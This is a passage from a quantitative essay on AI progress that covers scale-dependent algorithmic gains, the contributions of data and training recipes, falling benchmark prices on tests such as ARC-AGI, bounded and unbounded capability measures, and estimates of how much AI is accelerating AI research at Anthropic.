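| 10^23 | 110 | 120 | 10× | 115 | 3.2× |
| 10^24 | 120 | 130 | 10× | 130 | 10× |
| 10^25 | 130 | 140 | 10× | 145 | 32× |
| 10^26 | 140 | 150 | 10× | 160 | 100× |

A researcher who tested only at 10^24 FLOP would judge the two methods equally good, because the difference appears when compute grows. If a developer using method B multiplies its compute by five every year, its saving over the old method grows 2.2-fold a year. An observer would record this growth as algorithmic progress, although nobody has discovered anything new.

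If compute then stops growing, the saving from method B stops growing too, and so does measured progress. A steady supply of new methods like A would keep raising capability on the same compute. How much progress to expect on a flat compute budget therefore depends heavily on whether past progress came more from methods like A or methods like B.

### Experiments on LSTMs and Transformers

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), which tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

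They first tested single innovations on a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Switching the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, from SGD to the newer AdamW cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range cut it by about as much. A newer way of representing word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, a different mathematical function inside each layer by 1.17, and newer schedules for the size of each adjustment by less than 5%.

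These savings do not multiply. The tests on single components implied that undoing four innovations together would raise the compute needed 3.4-fold, but it rose only 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. Even with generous estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

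They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The models had between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs staying below 10^17. To reach the same loss, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

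The saving grows because the slopes differ. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues find that the Transformer's loss falls as C^(-0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(-0.067), where C is training compute. For equal loss,

C(LSTM) ∝ C(Transformer)^(0.093/0.067)

and 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39. The saving is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase.

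The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is an exception to Toby Ord's claim that better algorithms lower the constant in a scaling law but do not change its exponent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM, but about 1,700 times as much with a Transformer. Innovations since 2017 fit his claim much better. A Transformer with four components reverted to earlier versions has an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern Transformer's.

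Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale, the move from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. They calculated its effect from published formulas instead of training models. The two methods perform almost equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but Kaplan's becomes less efficient as runs grow, and by 2 × 10^23 FLOP a developer using it would need nearly ten times as much compute for the same performance.

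| Saving relative to an LSTM | At the 2023 compute frontier | At the 2025 compute frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| From the two scale-dependent changes | 2,700× | about 8,000× |
| From everything else they measured | about 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Share of the logarithmic gain from the two changes | 89% | 91% |

The 6,930-fold total amounts to 2.23× a year from 2012 to 2023. The 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain is only about 3 times as large, and better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations might explain the remaining difference.

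The measured rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year, efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays flat relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. A high measured rate since 2012 therefore doesn't guarantee that today's methods are still improving.

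### What a halt in compute would do

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain would have been only 155-fold, or about half as much progress in logarithmic terms. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Byrnes similarly guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

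The flat-budget forecasts would be lower if the same share of algorithmic progress depended on scale today. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and half of that gain, on a log scale, needs growing compute. On a flat budget, cheaper chips would keep compute growing at about a quarter of its present logarithmic pace, so a quarter of the scale-dependent half would continue. Capability would then rise by about 5.5 ECI points a year, compared with 7.6 if all algorithmic progress continued and 14 at today's pace. The historical share may be a poor guide, though, because it depends so much on a single change of design.

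Scale dependence slows progress even if research continues as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, when compute stops growing, researchers can't run enough experiments to find new methods. If both effects are real, even a large research staff with fixed compute would find fewer new methods, and its existing methods would stop yielding larger savings.

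### Doubts about scale dependence

The largest doubt is about extrapolation, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to 2 × 10^23, more than five orders of magnitude further. A small error in slope becomes a large error in the result over that range. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction in a sensitivity test, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, around a central estimate of 3,360×. Most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes, so its main source is much more certain than its size.

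The LSTM's measured slope may also be too shallow, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM at each size might shrink the gap. Earlier results are mixed on whether design affects the exponent. One comparison of translation models found little difference in how performance improved with data, while a study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers.

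Some evidence points to more scale dependence than Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. They treated the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. In both, the saving grows with compute. The gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, because training can only strengthen successes if the model sometimes succeeds. Nobody has measured this cleanly, and the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

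The record of past algorithmic progress is also subject to the selection problem that Cunningham and colleagues raised. Researchers who expected ever-larger training runs had little reason to pursue a method that worked very well at 10^18 FLOP but gave no benefit at 10^24, so the record is weak evidence of what they would find if compute stopped growing.

Forethought adds that scaling makes such methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM, but at 10^15 FLOP a careless test could have missed the difference. On this view, stopping scaling would make the next advance like the Transformer harder to notice as well as less valuable. But developers who stopped scaling today would do so at far more than 10^18 FLOP. Forethought points out that many methods that only work at such scales may still be undiscovered, in which case progress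 at fixed compute could be faster than the past suggests.

### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the effects of training data instead of running their own experiments. One of those studies found that a carefully filtered dataset reduced the compute needed tenfold, but that most common web datasets are within a factor of three of each other. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that improvements in data account for most algorithmic progress.

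Millidge's best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose design and training setup are almost the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that are much closer to the tasks developers care about. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions generated by other AI models, which Millidge likens to preparing a child for an exam from birth.

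Developers' spending supports this. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. As far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from large AI developers. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and build copies of websites where models can practise. Millidge presents no measurements, but proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to determine where the gains come from.

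In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

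Here, too, multiplying the separate savings overstates the combined saving. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57× a year. That rate is close to the 1.6× to 1.7× from the GPT-2 calculations and well below the 3× to 10× of the statistical estimates. The low figures all come from small models, as they would if the gains depended on scale, but the statistical estimates could also be too high.

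The experiment probably overstates the value of data for the largest models. Removing junk helps a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large one can absorb junk and still learn from whatever is useful in it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until no filtering at all worked best. But better recipes may matter more at scale, because many of them keep long training runs from failing and let developers use more chips at once, benefits that a comparison at 10^19 FLOP would not measure.

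The case for data and the case for scale dependence also rest on different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a fixed collection of web text, and practice at answering exam questions barely helps a model predict ordinary web pages. The podcast's experiment uses benchmark scores, which such practice can raise a lot. So data might explain at most a factor of 3 when progress is measured by loss and a factor of 12 when it is measured by benchmarks, without contradiction. Because the ECI is built from benchmarks, data probably contribute more to its growth than the work on loss implies.

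Even if better data do not require larger training runs, a flat budget could still slow progress badly. Millidge thinks spending on data has plausibly been growing three- or fourfold a year, as fast as spending on compute. Most of the datasets in the podcast's experiment are also different selections from the same web archive, and the gains from filtering it better will eventually run out. New data would then have to come from paid experts or AI models. The experiment tested neither source, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher cited in the Dwarkesh Podcast report, suggests that automated researchers could speed up work on data, since they can test a change by training small models and comparing the scores.

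## What has become cheaper, and what the gains are worth

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency describe what developers save when they train a model, while customers care about the cost of getting a piece of work done. That cost has been falling much faster than the price of chips for work that an earlier model could already do, but it has been rising for the hardest work that any model can do.

### The price of a fixed score

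In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They calculated the price of a whole test by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used when Epoch AI ran the benchmark. The token prices were those Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025 for the cheapest provider of each model. The price per token alone would be misleading, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still cost more if it writes ten times as many tokens.

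They then fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

where t is time in years and the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The coefficient β2 shows how fast the price falls for an unchanged score. Their main results cover only the best-value models, those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% range | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, without cheaper hardware |
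|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | – | – |

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The fall in open-weight prices is therefore better evidence of technical progress than the fall in prices overall, which may partly reflect shrinking profit margins. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in running models is about 3× a year. This includes gains from distillation, which save users money but don't advance the frontier.

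The 3× rate comes from looking only at the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test. Buyers who choose the best-value models still get the 3× rate.

The headline figures could also be too low because of the choice of regression. When Gundlach and colleagues predict scores from time and price instead, a year of progress on GPQA Diamond adds 0.68 to the log odds and a tenfold higher price adds 0.57. A year of progress therefore raises scores as much as a roughly 16-fold higher price, which is three times the figure in the table. (This assumes the price coefficient is the effect of a tenfold change, the only reading that matches their reported fits.) With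 scattered data, the two directions of a regression give different slopes, and the true slope often lies between them.

Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found the same pattern with larger falls, of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but it used prices per token and fewer models. Prices likely fall fastest at the top because the first model to reach a new score is often very inefficient.

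### The price of the best score

Customers who always want the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Tokens got cheaper, but the record holders used many more of them. If tokens become ten times cheaper and the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times as much. The range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

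Some of the progress on these benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. Among the best-value models, the log odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year at a constant price. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Holding the price constant reduced the measured progress by just 15% on the mathematics benchmark and 19% on the software benchmark.

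The result for mathematics can be reconciled with Ord's comparison of two Anthropic models, in which longer reasoning accounted for 92% of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME. If tokens become five times cheaper, a model can reason five times as long for the same money, so most of the gain could come from longer reasoning without customers paying more.

Prices at a single date also show how expensive the last few benchmark points are. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) scores the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 51, 55 and 59 on an index of many tests. Going from 51 to 55 multiplied the cost per task by about 2.5, and going from 55 to 59 doubled it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point higher at about three times the cost, though part of that increase may reflect different profit margins.

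### What happened to the price of o3's score

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord made a cost forecast that we can now check. OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles at about $3,000 per task, compared with $3 for a person. Ord expected costs to fall about 4-fold a year (3-fold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from chips), which would close the gap in five years. Allowing for uncertainty, he guessed that AI would exceed 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

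Most of the fall happened in the first year. Willison quotes a December 2025 note by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, which estimates o3's cost at $4,500 per task and reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task. At the 4.2-fold annual decline given by Ord's method, this 390-fold reduction would have taken more than four years. The higher estimate of o3's cost makes little difference, since the extra factor of 1.5 takes about three months at that rate.

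The price has very probably dropped below the human level since then. In ARC Prize's verified results, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at the end of July 2026. According to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), which cites ARC Prize, the same model cost $0.04 per task on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Unless the easier puzzles cost 75 times as much, the model was cheaper than the human price of $3 about eighteen months after Ord's forecast. He was right that this would take less than six years, but the rate of price decline he used was far too slow.

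The 390-fold fall in one year is not a general rate of progress either, because o3's starting price was unusually high. OpenAI had run the model many times in parallel on each puzzle, and later systems cut costs largely by running fewer parallel attempts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the test as "applying near-max resources". The same model had scored 76% with much less compute, and on Ord's figures, raising that score by 12 points took roughly 100 times as much.

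The version of o3 that scored 88% was not for sale either. ARC Prize reports that it had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that the version OpenAI released was a different model, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

Later models may also have learned this type of puzzle. The test presents its coloured grids as numbers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned colours. They conclude that models now overfit the benchmark, but cannot measure by how much. Some of the fall in price is therefore specific to ARC-AGI, and a customer with an unfamiliar problem would see a smaller fall.

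ARC-AGI-2 has a similar history. In late 2025, Chollet and colleagues verified that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for $0.81 per task. When the company Poetiq added a program that made the model check and revise its answers, the score rose to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61% for $0.04 per task, almost 800 times cheaper than Poetiq's system but only about 20 times cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro alone. The measured rate of price decline depends heavily on whether the starting point is an ordinary product or an expensive first attempt.

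One benchmark can show that costs don't always fall at the 4-fold rate Ord used, but it can't establish a better rate for AI in general. The regressions in *The Price of Progress* are more useful for estimating that rate. They show costs falling by a factor of 5 to 12 a year, which would have closed Ord's thousandfold gap in about three to four years.

Meanwhile, the most expensive tests are now newer ones. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the original puzzles, which are now too easy to distinguish the best models. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,470 human attempts.

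But the GPT-6 Astra results show that a better score can cost less. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model scored 35% for about $49,800 with reasoning turned off and 63% for $26,100 with reasoning at the maximum setting, since a player that works out the rules wastes fewer moves. With OpenAI's own software, which let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, the score at the maximum setting rose to 99% and the cost fell to $17,300.

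### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether returns diminish depends partly on the unit of measurement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines this by comparing two developers. One keeps its spending flat and gains only from better chips and algorithms, while the other also raises its spending exponentially. The question is whether the second developer's lead lasts.

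On any measure with an upper limit, the lead eventually disappears. A test score can't exceed 100%, so both developers end up close to the same ceiling, though the gap first widens and may take a long time to close. On a measure without a limit, whether the lead lasts depends on how fast the measure grows with effective compute C. Assuming the curve is reasonably regular, the lead shrinks to nothing if the measure grows more slowly than ln ln C (the logarithm of the logarithm of C), and otherwise some lead remains for good.

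To see why, suppose chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, while the first developer's spending stays flat and the second's grows 3.5-fold. The first developer's ln C rises by 1.50 a year and the second's by 2.75, so the difference grows by 1.25 every year. But the ratio of the two ln C values settles at 2.75/1.50, or 1.83. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.61. The table also gives the value of each measure on a flat budget.

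| Measure | Progress on a flat budget | Lead of a developer whose spending keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, with a ceiling of 100% | Slows as it nears the ceiling | Widens, then disappears |
| ln ln C | Slows without stopping | Settles at a constant |
| ln C | Same gain every year | Widens by the same amount every year |
| A power of C | Same percentage gain every year | Widens exponentially |

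Both the top and the bottom rows can describe the same model. Fogelson and colleagues show this with a simple account of errors. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, a single wrong token ruins it, and the model produces each right token with probability e^(-L), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove. Then

accuracy = e^(-L·T)

error rate ≈ L · T, when errors are rare

Halving the error rate requires halving L, which takes about 90 times the compute with the Chinchilla exponent. Cutting errors tenfold, say from 1% to 0.1%, takes about three million times the compute. At the growth rates above, effective compute rises 90-fold in 1.6 years, or in three years if the budget stays flat.

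Seen as a test score, the reward for those 90 multiples is tiny, because a model that was right 99% of the time is now right 99.5% of the time. But consider a task of n steps in which every step has to succeed. If each step fails with probability ε, the longest task that the model completes with probability q has

n = ln(q) / ln(1-ε) ≈ -ln(q) / ε

steps. With q at 50%, an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.5% allows 138. The half-point gain in accuracy doubles the length of task the model can do. Accuracy has a ceiling, but task length doesn't.

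In chess, too, the value of more compute depends on the goal. A program's Elo rating rises roughly with the logarithm of its compute, and the best programs could keep gaining rating points against each other for a long time. Against people, the relevant measure is the share of games won, which can't pass 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help anyone who only wants to defeat humans.

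The factor of 90 is an illustration, not a measurement. Reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, so one wrong token doesn't have to ruin an answer. Steps in a real task also don't fail independently, since a model that misunderstands the task will get many of them wrong.

### Linear in points, exponential in task length

The ECI and METR's time horizon show the same contrast in real data. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas the time horizon has grown exponentially. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Todd's review of forecasts suggests that growth has not slowed since that estimate.

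The two trends are compatible. If the horizon doubles every seven months while the ECI gains 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 8 points, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The true figure may be lower than 8, because the two trends cover different periods and recent doublings have probably been quicker. Neither trend is the "real" rate of progress, because the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale. The ECI's statistical model treats equal steps as roughly equal changes in the log odds of success, and plotting the odds instead would show exponential growth in the same test results.

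The time horizon has grown much faster than the error model predicts. If each doubling required 90 times the effective compute, a doubling would take about 20 months at the growth rates above. In seven months, effective compute grows only about fivefold, or tenfold if algorithms improve at Ho's faster rate. Lower pretraining loss is therefore not the only thing that lets models handle longer tasks. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates. The ECI supports this, because the best models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year since reasoning models appeared. That figure probably understates what the older approach could do, because developers now put their best efforts into reasoning models.

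On a flat budget, the task-length horizon would still grow exponentially if chips and algorithms kept improving at their present pace. At 54% of the current rate of progress, it would double about every 13 months instead of every seven. This is the same slowdown that cuts the ECI's gain from 14 points a year to 7.6, though it looks less serious when measured in task length.

### From capability to useful work

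A logarithm can turn into constant or even rising returns if value grows exponentially with capability. Let capability be k · ln C, and suppose the value of a model's work multiplies by the same factor with every extra point, so that value equals e^(v · capability) for some constant v. Substituting gives

value = C^(k·v)

If k·v is below 1, each extra unit of effective compute adds less value than the last. At 1, each unit adds the same value, and above 1, each adds more. The benchmark curve is the same in all three cases, so an investor can't use it to tell which one applies.

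Time horizons can be used to estimate returns roughly. If a model's value is proportional to the length of task it can complete, a seven-month doubling time means that value grows about 3.3-fold a year. The cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, so developers would be getting nearly constant returns on their spending. With the previous year's chips and algorithms, the same increase in budget would let models complete tasks only about 1.7 times as long. On this scale, better chips and algorithms have almost exactly offset diminishing returns, though only with budgets that kept growing.

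Nobody knows whether value is proportional to task length. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI model. One checks its code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, so better models matter less to this engineer as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and benefits from every doubling of the task length the model can handle. A third kind of customer, who needs the best available system to beat a competitor, may pay a great deal for a one-point gain in accuracy.

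For many jobs, value probably rises steeply at first and then levels off as models become more reliable. If a job has 20 steps and is worthless unless all of them are right, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds 12% of the time. Its success rate rises to 36% at 95% reliability, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%. In the middle of this range, a few points of accuracy turn an unusable product into one worth buying. The last improvement, from 99% to 99.9%, takes the most compute and adds only 16 percentage points. Returns can keep rising across the economy only if longer or harder jobs become feasible as the easier ones level off.

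Revenue is the most direct evidence of what customers will pay. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, and so has its compute. This amounts to constant returns in revenue, unless Ord is right that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. Benchmark scores, by contrast, rise logarithmically with compute.

Revenue understates the gains in one respect. If the price of a given quality of work falls 5.3-fold in a year and revenue triples, customers are buying about 16 times as much work, adjusted for quality. Official statistics treat computers similarly. However, the adjustment relies on benchmark prices, and much of the extra output may be work nobody would have paid for at the old price. For example, a customer who asks for ten drafts instead of one because drafts are now almost free does not get ten times the benefit.

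Tests built from professional work are closer to what employers want than puzzles are. Willison reports that scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of knowledge-work tasks, rose from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released about four months later. At its usual pace, the ECI would have risen by about 5 points in that time. So a modest step on a logarithmic scale can accompany a large change in how much of a professional's work a model can do. But GDPval is also bounded, so its scores can't keep rising like this. Once models match professionals on nearly all of its tasks, further gains will have to come from longer projects, lower prices or work that people can't do at all.

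## How strongly AI now speeds up its own development

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They multiplied the return to research by AI's effect on research effort and by the effect of better algorithms on capability. The product must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, and they estimated it at a little over 0.5.

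### The 15% threshold

They calculated the return to research, r, by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assumed that both grow threefold a year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The efficiency figure comes from the 2024 study of pretraining. The effort figure reflects growth in AI companies' staff and chips, each of which has roughly tripled every year.

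For the response of capability to algorithms, they used their slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Nobody has measured how much research effort rises per ECI point, so they solved for the value x that reaches the threshold:

1 × 6.5 × x = 1, so x = 0.154

A model that scores one point higher than its predecessor would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had raised its research productivity by 15%. (Strictly, a logarithmic rise of 0.154 is an increase of 17%. The percentages in this calculation are logarithmic, as in the paper.)

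Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed about a similarly recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Since ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives 0.56, well below 1.

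The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. The fourfold gain also covers only people's own work, but research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, four times the labour with the same compute only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4% per point.

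But an average can also understate the recent gain per point. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing.

AI's help could double a company's pace of progress even below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If staff and experimental compute keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually makes algorithmic progress 1 / (1 - 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without AI. This leaves out growth in training compute, which would add to the effect. The extra speed would fade if staff and experimental compute stopped growing.

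### How the threshold moves

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold drops to 7%. The 9% estimate is then above the threshold.

But the growth accounting showed that the tenfold rate fits poorly with a slope of 6.5 points. A slope of about 3.5 points fits better and raises the threshold to 13%, so 9% is again too low.

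The tenfold rate also describes recent years, when AI was already helping with research. At 9% per point and 14 points a year, AI would have multiplied research effort by about 3.4 a year, on top of the threefold growth in staff and chips. Research effort would also have grown about tenfold a year, which brings r back to 1 and raises the threshold to 28%. OpenAI's use of compute suggests that AI's role in research is growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, though probably from a small base.

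Gains that depend on scale also raise the threshold, because improvements that help only in larger runs can't sustain acceleration when training compute is fixed. If such improvements account for half of a threefold yearly gain, measured logarithmically, r falls to 0.5.

| Assumption | Return to research r | ECI points per unit of log compute | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
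| Original calibration | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| 10× a year, with the slope corrected | 2.1 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 10× a year, with the slope corrected and research effort also growing 10× | 1.0 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 3× a year, half of it dependent on scale | 0.5 | 6.5 | 31% |
| 1.5× a year, the rate measured at small scale | 0.4 | 6.5 | 42% |

The 9% estimate passes the threshold only in the second row, where the inputs are least consistent. The calibration is therefore moderate evidence that the loop was below the threshold, at least on average over the period to mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the newest models. The most useful missing number is how much more research a company gets done after adopting a better model.

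### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to check whether a company's models are improving faster than before. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

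In Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

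The 95% interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. For models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access. Dates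 matter because more frequent releases can look like faster progress if a chart holds the best score flat between them, as Epoch AI notes in describing its own tests for acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

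Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, so its judgement deserves weight, but more on the direction of the change than on the exact factor of two.

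Anthropic's estimate was only slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. Brinsa reports that one indicator in the private version of the same document implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

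### How much faster researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have become more than twice as fast. It would need to be 2.7 times as fast if algorithms were previously improving tenfold a year, and 3.5 times as fast if they were improving threefold.

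Labour has to rise by even more than algorithmic progress, because research also depends on experimental compute. Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, which requires four to nine times as much labour if labour and compute matter equally. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required increase in labour may be about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is similar to Cotra's estimate. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

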